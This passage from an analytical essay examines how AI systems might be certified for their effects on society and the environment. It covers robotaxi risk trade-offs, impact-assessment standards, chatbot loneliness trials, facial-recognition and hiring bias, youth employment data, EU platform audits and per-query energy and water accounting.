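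The robotaxis that kill 30 pedestrians a year would be hard to justify at this step. People who walk and never ride bear more risk, and cleaner air is poor compensation. The makers would have to change the car, restrict where it drives or offer those pedestrians something substantial, such as money for safer crossings.

However, the definition does not settle what counts as a reasonable objection. A person who only walks can reasonably object that the robotaxis add 10 in a million to the yearly risk of death, while an average car user can reasonably object that refusing them would forgo a reduction of at least 30 in a million. PRAISE formally considers only objections to deployment, so it may favour keeping the roads as they are even when that is more dangerous.

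Porter and colleagues also answer Munn, who calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They reply that their method defines its terms, includes a place to discuss trade-offs, and can use ordinary engineering evidence. They also expect regulators to make ethics increasingly hard to ignore. Their points about the method are good, but whether ethics becomes hard to ignore depends on regulators, since a company can currently ignore an ethical assurance case without penalty.

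The method's main practical weakness, which Porter and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has settled how to measure many of the benefits and harms. They propose judging the method by whether teams can carry it out, whether it reveals problems that other methods miss, and whether it leads to fairer systems. The robotaxi service is invented, so it can't show whether the method meets these criteria. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) took a step towards real use by applying the method to an AI voice agent in healthcare.

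### Impact assessments and the engineers who make them

Two published standards offer more routine procedures. IEEE 7010, published in 2020 by the engineering association IEEE, recommends assessing a system's effects on human well-being throughout the system's life. Developers first consult users and other affected people about possible effects. They then choose indicators from twelve areas, including health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life. They collect data, improve the system and repeat the process. For example, a robotaxi company might survey older residents before and after launch about whether they feel safe crossing the road. If fewer feel safe after launch, the company should investigate, but the standard gives no figure at which the service fails.

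ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is broader and gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, who should be responsible for the assessment, and who should approve it. The written assessment describes the system, its data, where it will operate, the affected parties, the expected benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. An organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry out impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how. Because it contains guidance and not requirements, even a thorough assessment shows only that somebody considered the effects and recorded their reasoning, not that the effects are acceptable.

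Engineers find some of these questions much easier than others. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about how the eight Australian principles related to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, human, social and environmental well-being in 11, and human-centred values in only 3.

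The participants could describe specific reliability problems and remedies, such as unusual cases missing from the training data or recalibrating a model on new data. They were much less specific about social effects. One said of a technology's effects on society, "It's not an easy thing to see". Another had built a tool around criteria agreed with a client, who then ignored its recommendations and used different criteria. Even a careful assessment by the developers could not have predicted the effects of that decision.

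The environment was easier to discuss when a project had an environmental purpose, such as protecting a threatened species. In projects with Indigenous communities, the partners insisted on benefiting from the work itself, for instance by gaining digital skills, as well as from the finished system. This is a useful correction to assessments that consider only what happens after launch.

These counts don't measure how well engineers can apply each principle, because the interviewers first asked them to choose the three or four most relevant to their work. The participants also all came from one research organisation and were interviewed in early 2021. The pattern is still plausible, because engineers have had decades of practice with reliability but very little training in judging whether a product is good for a society.

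### Who sets the threshold?

In practice, standards committees often decide whose well-being to protect and how much risk to tolerate when they choose what to measure and what score is good enough. Their members know which requirements are testable. But the public cannot vote these members out, and many of them work for companies that will have to meet the standard.

A group of certification experts therefore wants governments to set the objectives. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI* (2024) reports their view that these decisions should not be made in "standards-setting rooms". If governments do not set the objectives, developers may pick whichever framework suits them. Governments also have the authority to weigh road deaths against jobs and public spending, unlike a committee on camera software.

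British practice combines official judgement with consultation. The UK Government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends explicit steps to involve the public alongside cost-benefit analysis. HSE, the safety regulator, received more than 150 responses when it consulted on its general approach, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Many came from organisations responding for several interested parties, so the consultation reached more people than it had responses, but consultations can easily miss people whom no organisation represents.

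Governments have a conflict of interest when they use AI themselves, because an agency that wants to save money may also judge its own project. Under guidance from the Australian Department of Finance, agencies should document a system's purpose, consider alternatives without AI, consult the groups it will affect, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Australia's principles partly address the conflict by saying that people should have a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects them.

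Porter and colleagues would give the affected parties a direct part in the decision. This is fairest to people who bear a risk they did not choose, but future generations cannot take part, and a well-funded company can dominate the discussion. Porter and colleagues want an independent participant, such as an ethicist, and strong representation for the most vulnerable groups. But if every group had a veto, taxi drivers could block a service that saved many lives.

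The public may also demand far more safety than the experts do. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. In the example, the lower standard would allow at most 20 to 25 deaths a year, and the higher one only one. Delaying the use of self-driving cars until they meet either standard could lead to many deaths.

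Elected governments should set the limits on risk after hearing from the people exposed to it, and standards committees should work out how to test compliance. The affected groups would have a right to challenge the outcome but not a general veto. Governments can still get the limits wrong, but the public can see who chose them and demand a change.

### Can anyone test so wide a standard?

Critics can object that a standard covering all of society is no longer an engineering standard. A tester can measure how many pedestrians a detector misses, but "benefits society" has no test method or pass mark. A company could always find some benefit to report, and might use it to excuse a poor safety record. Practical frameworks for trustworthy AI are also "not yet a reality", according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025).

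It is best to divide the broad aim into separate requirements, each with a named group, a measure and a limit. For example, a city can test whether pedestrian deaths per mile walked have risen, whereas "the car is good for pedestrians" is too vague to test. Koopman recommends a similar approach for automated cars, with a minimum standard for each important concern and no single score combining them. A company then can't use cheaper fares to make up for exceeding the limit on deaths.

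A narrower standard would also involve value judgements. A certifier that counts only total deaths has decided that their distribution does not matter. Leaving out privacy or lost work gives those harms a weight of zero, and nobody has to defend that choice if the standard never mentions them.

The objection still holds for the most general wording. No test can establish that a car benefits all human beings, so a certificate should not include that claim. The aim of benefiting everyone can still guide which systems people build and which effects they investigate.

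## Can effects on people and society be measured well enough to certify?

A requirement with a named group, a measure and a limit is useful only if somebody can take the measurement. This is usually possible for an *acute* harm. When a car hits a pedestrian, the crash has a time, a place and a victim, and the car's log records the detector's output. A slow or spread-out harm has no single event to examine. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may see friends a little less each month, a doctor who reads scans with AI may get worse at reading them alone, and an industry may hire fewer beginners. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to develop ways to analyse such chronic risks as well as acute ones. Thomas and colleagues find that AI assurance mostly deals with harm to individuals, and much less with harm to groups or whole societies.

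To certify anything about an effect on people, a certifier needs:

- a baseline, meaning how people would fare without the system
- evidence that the system causes the difference
- a threshold that separates a pass from a fail
- somebody who is responsible for the result and able to change it

Waymo's crash record comes close to meeting all these needs. Police records provide the baseline, crash reports describe who hit whom, a regulator could set a maximum rate, and Waymo controls the cars.

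### Chatbots and loneliness

Randomised trials are the best way to establish a cause, because chance alone decides who gets which treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups.

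People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't come from the randomisation, and somebody having a bad month may have talked more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions that the researchers registered in advance. Those questions concerned the voices and the topics, and the differences between them were small. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

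*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared two groups over three weeks. One talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while the other played word games instead. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people. In their trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of an open model every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotions and signs of interest in the user. Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The warm versions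 also left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval is narrow enough for a certifier to rule out all but a tiny effect over four weeks, but not an effect that takes years to build up.

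*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that took AI away from 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. The group's emotional state and general well-being did not change measurably.

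This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation in the MIT trial, but it is fragile. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. In the two-week group, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. The benefit was also no larger for people who used ChatGPT more each day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long daily use caused the loneliness Fang and colleagues observed.

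An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small for one person. A decrease of that size would move somebody of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. But suppose 5 percent of 100 million users are above a cutoff for severe loneliness. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's rises by 0.10 standard deviations, 6.1 percent will be above the cutoff, which is about 1.1 million more people.

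Certifiers have to choose between trials that are too short to detect a slow harm and longer studies that can't establish its cause. For example, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, about a year apart and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and they had chosen to use the service themselves, so the study can't show that companionship caused the lower well-being.

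### Unequal errors

Differences in error rates are easier to measure, because the tester knows the right answer. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that their miss rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, with no comparable gap for gender or skin tone. This may be partly because children appear smaller in the image, so *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) controls for size when comparing groups. Engineers need to know the cause to repair the detector, but it shouldn't affect the pass mark, because a child the car fails to detect is in danger whatever the cause.

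British police, for example, use face-matching software to search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an audit. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the audit. Testers reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 police study of different software, and searched for these people among about 180,000 images. In some searches the volunteer was not in the collection, so any match was false. The software gives each match a similarity score, and users can choose to see only matches above a threshold.

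| Group | False match, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the software produced a false match in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women and 0.4 percent of searches for Black men. At the higher threshold it produced no false matches, but it was then least likely to find the right person if that person was Black.

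The laboratory also defined the software as "equitable" if the groups' results did not differ, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if the difference had no practical consequence for the people concerned. Few fairness tests have such a clear pass mark, but the significance condition is badly chosen because it is easier to meet with a small test. If the software falsely matched 3 of 100 Black volunteers and none of 100 white ones, the difference would not be significant and the software would pass. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, the difference would be significant. A better rule would set a maximum error rate for every group and require enough tests to show that each group is below it.

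Measuring a bias does not reduce it unless someone acts on the result. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not previously known of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office replies that trained officers check every match, but the audit did not measure how many false matches they catch. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm that showed no significant differences between groups at suitable settings.

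### When the same people are refused everywhere

An audit of one organisation can miss a harm that appears only when many organisations use the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All of them used software from pymetrics that scored applicants by how they played online games.

Under the "four-fifths rule," American regulators may investigate hiring if a group's success rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But the rule is meant for individual jobs, and when each job was checked separately, 10.6 percent failed for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of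 all applications from Black people. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but its official example appears to pool data from different employers, which would hide failures in individual jobs.

The researchers also counted the people whom the software rejected for every job they applied for. Among people who applied for four jobs, it rejected 10 percent for all four. The software rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so independent decisions would reject about 0.418^4, or 3 percent, of these people four times. Among people who applied for ten jobs, it rejected 4 percent for all ten, compared with about 1 in 6,000 if the decisions were independent. These comparisons are rough because some jobs were harder to get than others, but the researchers' own calculation allows for that and still finds more people rejected for every job than chance would produce.

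The excess does not prove that sharing a supplier caused the harm. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for every job they chose, and separate employers might have rejected them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent. But the researchers had deliberately made the applications about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to reject.

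Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If three people apply to two companies with one job each, one person will be left without a job whether or not the companies share a ranking. A shared algorithm therefore changes who is unemployed, but not necessarily how many people are. It may also make bias easier to find and remove. The hiring example is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms exclude more people overall, but it covers only one round of hiring. If companies use the same ranking year after year, the same person will stay unemployed, while different rankings would spread unemployment across more people. Long unemployment is particularly damaging, so regulators should measure how long people go without a job as well as how many do.

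No employer can see this pattern in its own records. A certifier could approve the software at all 156 employers and still miss the people that every employer rejected. The supplier has the data to count these people and could report the number.

### Young workers and the limits of national data

Even excellent data can leave the cause of an economy-wide change uncertain. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

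The 19 percent is the gap in employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent, a gap of this size would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by about 11 percent. The comparison also assumes that the two groups would have developed alike without AI. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and they affect some industries more than others. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who examined an earlier version of the research with a gap of 16 percent, consider the diagnosis flawed. But SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, points to other studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

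Evidence from other countries is just as mixed:

- In France, the Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.
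- In Norway, 35 percent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI made young workers especially vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).
- A Swedish study, which Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes, attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. It also found that young people were losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rose.

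The Norwegian result is evidence against a large effect, because heavier use should make one easier to detect. It is not decisive, since employers in countries with stronger job protection may react more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a French Treasury paper, describes the net effect on employment as still uncertain, partly because too little time has passed. A clearer effect may still appear, as firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years in a survey of some 7,000 French firms that Genre and Parpais describe.

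Even a definite answer would not help anyone certify a product. If AI caused the whole American gap, it did so through many models and the decisions of thousands of employers. Nobody could calculate how much one chatbot contributed, and its developer could not close the gap alone.

### Auditing the procedure instead

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of attribution by requiring a procedure instead of a result. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess at least once a year whether their services contribute to systemic risks, including harm to elections, fundamental rights, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must then reduce the risks they find, pay for a yearly independent audit, and publish the results. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

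The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. For each duty, the auditors rated the company's compliance "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A positive rating on risk assessment means the company carried out the assessment the law requires. Readers can't infer that the platform leaves teenagers' mental health unharmed, because the Act sets no maximum level of harm for an auditor to check. The companies also choose their own auditors, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did.

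A duty to follow a procedure can still change what a company does. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case over whether TikTok had properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. In August, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards permanently, without the Commission having to prove that anyone had become addicted.

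The Act also requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider a similar rule for hiring software, since they could do their own study only because pymetrics shared its data voluntarily. Such access would probably reveal more about slow harms than another audit of procedures, because outsiders could look for effects the company had not thought to assess.

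### Can a pass mark survive?

Any measure may become unreliable once companies have to meet it to be certified. Developers typically train chatbots on people's ratings of short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overstate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot weeks later. If certification depended on a loneliness questionnaire, a developer could design a chatbot to reassure users about their social lives just before they answer it. Certifiers can make this harder by also counting how many people each user meets and having an independent team run the trial.

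Large developers have far more users than they need for trials that detect small effects. A trial that compares the final scores of two equal groups needs about 3,100 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 12,500 for an effect of 0.05. But some effects never appear in a trial, however large it is, because they depend on widespread use. When a few thousand people give up ChatGPT, their friends and colleagues still use it, and no employer changes its hiring plans in response.

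People also disagree about what well-being is. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, AI use worsened loneliness but had no detectable effect on general well-being, so whether a certifier found harm would have depended on the measure they chose. Some users may think that convenient help is worth seeing slightly fewer people. A certifier can avoid part of this dispute by certifying only a specific outcome, such as loneliness after four weeks, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to include.

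With current evidence, a regulator could treat the main effects as follows:

| Effect | Pass mark or monitoring | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | Maximum miss rate for each group | Car maker |
| False face matches | Maximum rate for each group, at the threshold in use | Police and supplier |
| Unequal selection in hiring | Limit for each job, not for pooled data | Employer and supplier |
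| Loneliness from a chatbot's design | Pass mark for short comparisons between versions; monitoring for longer effects | Developer |
| Lost professional skills | Regular tests without AI, with a minimum score | Employer |
| Rejection by every employer | Monitoring | Supplier and labour regulator |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Monitoring | Government |
| Damage to elections or public debate | Monitoring | Platform and government |

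The regulator could require a trial of each major chatbot redesign against the previous version, and refuse approval unless the results rule out an increase in loneliness above a set limit. The certificate would have to state the version, the length of the trial and the kind of people who took part. It would expire when the developer replaced the model, which may happen soon after the trial ends.

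Monitoring also needs a response agreed in advance, or a worrying figure will only lead to another argument about its cause. A government could decide, for example, to pay for more apprenticeships if the employment gap for young workers passes 25 percent. Apprenticeships would help those workers whether or not AI caused the gap.

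## What would a certificate have to say about the environment?

A data centre's electricity and water meters cover the whole building, so somebody has to decide how much of each reading belongs to one chatbot answer. Companies make that decision so differently that their published carbon figures for an answer differ more than thirtyfold. Although the meters make an AI system's effects on the environment look easier to certify than its effects on loneliness or jobs, certifying them still depends on how each company divides the readings.

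### What a system uses and what it does

A system's *footprint* is the environmental harm caused by building and running it, from mining metals for chips to cooling the data centre. The tasks the system performs can also harm or help the environment.

Suppose a learned system plans routes for a cargo ship that burns 30 tonnes of fuel a day and so emits about 93 tonnes of CO2. If better routes save 2 percent of the fuel, emissions fall by about 1.9 tonnes a day. Planning the routes might take 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, which adds 4 kilograms of CO2 on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. The saving is more than 400 times the emissions from planning. But one bad route that put the ship on a reef could do far more environmental damage than the computing.

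Engineers can assure a system's environmental effects with the methods they use to prevent injuries. For a farm robot that recognises weeds and sprays them, spraying pesticide into a stream is a hazard. The makers can forbid spraying within ten metres of open water, specify the crops, wind and light conditions in which the robot may work, and add a guard that uses satellite positioning and a map to close the valve near water. They also need to limit pesticide per hectare, because a robot that mistakes crops for weeds could avoid every stream and still spray far too much.

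Benefits are harder to certify, since the certifier has to know how much fuel or pesticide people would have used without the system. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption, if barriers to wider use come down. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) reviewed prominent claims of this kind. It found that the evidence tended to be weak and that most of the claims were about traditional AI, which uses much less energy than consumer chatbots and image generators. The group has a cause to promote, but it is right to distinguish the two kinds of AI, because fuel saved by a route planner doesn't reduce a chatbot's footprint.

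### Life-cycle assessment

*Life-cycle assessment*, the standard way to calculate a product's footprint, adds up the product's effects from raw materials to disposal. ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 set out the rules. The result depends heavily on where analysts draw the boundary, which functional unit they choose and how they allocate shared effects.

The *boundary* determines which activities count. It can include only the chips that run the model, or also the rest of the server, cooling, idle spare machines, chip factories and training. Even what counts as training is not obvious. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a study of the speech model Moshi, includes failed training runs, debugging and early experiments. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, note that most published estimates focus on electricity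 and provide little information about manufacturing or water.

The *functional unit* is the amount of useful work the footprint covers, such as one answer of 400 tokens (words or parts of words). "One prompt" is a poor unit because a prompt can ask for the name of a capital city or for a week's worth of programming.

*Allocation* divides a shared burden among the things that caused it. Suppose training a model emits 20,000 tonnes of CO2 and the model stays in use for a year. Each answer's share is about 0.05 grams if the model gives a billion answers a day, and about 5.5 grams if it gives 10 million. The developer can't know the number of answers until it retires the model, so any per-answer figure it publishes at launch depends on a sales forecast.

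### The software carbon intensity formula

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, developed a simpler measure called *software carbon intensity*, which became the standard ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024. The formula is

(E × I + M) / R

- E is the electricity that the software uses, in kWh.
- I is the carbon intensity of that electricity, in grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e) per kWh. CO2e converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.
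- M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, in grams.
- R is the number of functional units, such as answers.

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) for each, on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. E is then 300,000 kWh. If the hardware adds 0.03 grams per query, M is 30 million grams, and the result is

(300,000 × 400 + 30,000,000) / 1,000,000,000 = 0.15 grams per query,

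or 150 tonnes a day. On a much cleaner grid, at 50 grams per kWh, the figure would fall to 0.045 grams, and two-thirds of that would come from making the hardware. Leaving out M therefore matters more as grids get cleaner. The formula doesn't cover water at all.

### Google's figures and Mistral's

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula with the same structure to Google's Gemini assistant in normal use. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2. Two outside consultancies reviewed the study.

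| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Median text prompt, May 2025 | Answer of 400 tokens |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions | 0.03 g CO2e | 1.14 g CO2e |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Grid accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Left out | Training, outside networks, users' devices | Training, users' devices |

Google and Mistral count emissions from electricity differently, so the table does not show that an answer from Mistral is 38 times as harmful as one from Google. Google's *market-based* accounting gives a company credit for the clean electricity it pays for, even if its servers draw power from a grid that burns gas at night. Mistral's *location-based* accounting uses the average emissions of the local grid. Google's electricity in 2024 came to 94 grams per kWh under market-based accounting and 345 under location-based accounting. Using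 the location-based figure would raise the reported emissions of a median Gemini prompt from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams.

Differences in the models, answer lengths, electricity grids and treatment of hardware could all contribute to this twelvefold gap, but nobody outside Mistral can separate their effects without its electricity figure.

Google counts only the water its data centres consume for cooling. Hindustan Times' *AI Data Centers Use Far More Water Than Most Tech Giants Report* cites an estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that Google consumes about three times as much indirectly, through power generation. Including this indirect use would bring the water consumed by a median prompt to roughly 1 mL. Mistral's figure of 45 mL also covers upstream effects, such as making the servers.

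The boundary also matters within Google's own data. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips use 0.14, the rest of the server 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

Google's choice of the median also lowers the figure. Google ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. It chose this over the mean because a few very demanding prompts can distort a mean. The median is a good choice for describing a typical prompt, but only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts. Suppose 90 prompts in 100 use 0.24 Wh each and the other ten use 5 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is about 0.72 Wh, so a total based on the median would be about a third of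 the true one.

An average for the grid has a similar weakness. A Harvard study from November 2026, described in CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*, estimated that 403 very large American data centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year. The Vanguard USA's *Study* reports that their share of regional emissions was 25.7 million tonnes of CO2. But as Libnanews' *Data centres* points out, this method does not show which power plants would have run without the data centres. If a gas plant has to run longer to supply a new data centre, the extra emissions per unit of electricity may be well above the grid's average.

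### From answers to agents

Newer evidence suggests that the figures for ordinary chat are about right. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to a common boundary of servers plus cooling and other overheads:

| Task | Typical energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
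| Task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

Five separate estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. But only 7 of the 132 estimates with an energy value include all four components in Google's study, and none of them includes the energy used to make the hardware.

The figure for agents is much less certain, because it comes from one heavy user. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of personal logs from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model and used an estimated 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330. About 96 percent of the tokens were text that the agent was rereading. AI companies don't publish how much energy rereading takes, so Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth as much as processing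 new text, in line with the prices they charge.

Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips. A certificate for an agent would need a better unit, such as mean energy per completed job on a fixed set of jobs, including the energy used in failed attempts.

### Electricity and water in total

In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion queries a day. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) estimates that these queries used 750 megawatt-hours a day, at 0.3 Wh each. That is about 0.27 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates data centres used in 2025. Data centres' consumption rose 17 percent that year, and the IEA expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity demand. It expects consumption by data centres that specialise in AI to triple over the same period.

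*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, reaches a similar total for 2025. AP's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) gives the report's figures as 448 TWh and 189 million tonnes of CO2, with AI using about a fifth of the energy.

Estimates of water use vary far more. The same UN report puts the water consumed in producing that electricity at 4.5 trillion litres, excluding cooling. Arup, an engineering firm, cites an IEA estimate of 0.56 trillion litres a year for data centres, rising to 1.2 trillion by 2030. The European Commission expects about 5 trillion by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Data centres' worldwide water use to hit 5 billion cubic metres*.

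Some published totals include the water that power plants *withdraw* from a river, even what they soon return, while others include only the water they *consume*, mostly by evaporation. TechRadar's *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* compares two such figures. The think tank Ceres estimated that generating power for data centres in seven states withdraws about 13 trillion litres a year. University researchers put indirect consumption for the whole country at about 0.8 trillion litres.

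A global total for water consumption is of little use to a certifier, because the harm depends on where the water is used. Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* reports that Amazon's data centres used 0.02 litres of water per kWh in Stockholm and 2.85 in Jakarta in 2025. A certificate should therefore give water use by site and state how short of water each region is.

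### When efficiency doesn't reduce the total

Total energy use is the energy per task times the number of tasks, so it rises whenever the number of tasks grows faster than efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to the same kinds of task, people would have run at least 15 times as many. But they also moved to more demanding tasks, such as video and agents.

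The *rebound* argument, or Jevons paradox, is that efficiency causes some of this growth by making AI cheaper. Hausfather notes that AI chips now do about 150 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as in 2016, and argues that such gains would already have reduced AI's energy use if they were going to.

A rise in total energy use doesn't by itself prove a rebound, because people may use AI more simply because it has become better. Suppose the energy per answer halves while the number of answers triples, so that total use rises by half. If the number of answers would have doubled anyway, total use would have doubled without the improvement, so efficiency saved energy. If the number would have stayed the same, efficiency caused the whole increase. In both cases, a certificate based on energy per answer would show a 50 percent improvement even though total use rose.

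### What the rules require

Most current rules require measurement or disclosure and set no limit:

| Rule | What it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14040, ISO 14044, ISO/IEC 21031 | Methods of calculation | None |
| EU data-centre reporting | Yearly energy and water data from sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | None |
| EU data-centre label | Grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency, first due in 2027 | None |
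| EU AI Act | Documentation of the energy used to train general-purpose models | None |
| EU minimum standards for data centres | Proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet decided |
| Dutch rule for new data centres | Power usage effectiveness | 1.2 |

The Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems sets no limit on environmental footprint either. The Australian government's guidance tells agencies to assess environmental effects but specifies no metric. KPBS's *Data centers are putting new strain on California’s grid* (2025) reports that California lawmakers shelved a bill in 2025 that would have made data centres disclose their electricity use, and that the governor vetoed another on water. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, negotiators launched a voluntary pledge to power AI with cleaner energy. CBS News reported that none of the American technology companies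 driving the construction boom had signed it.

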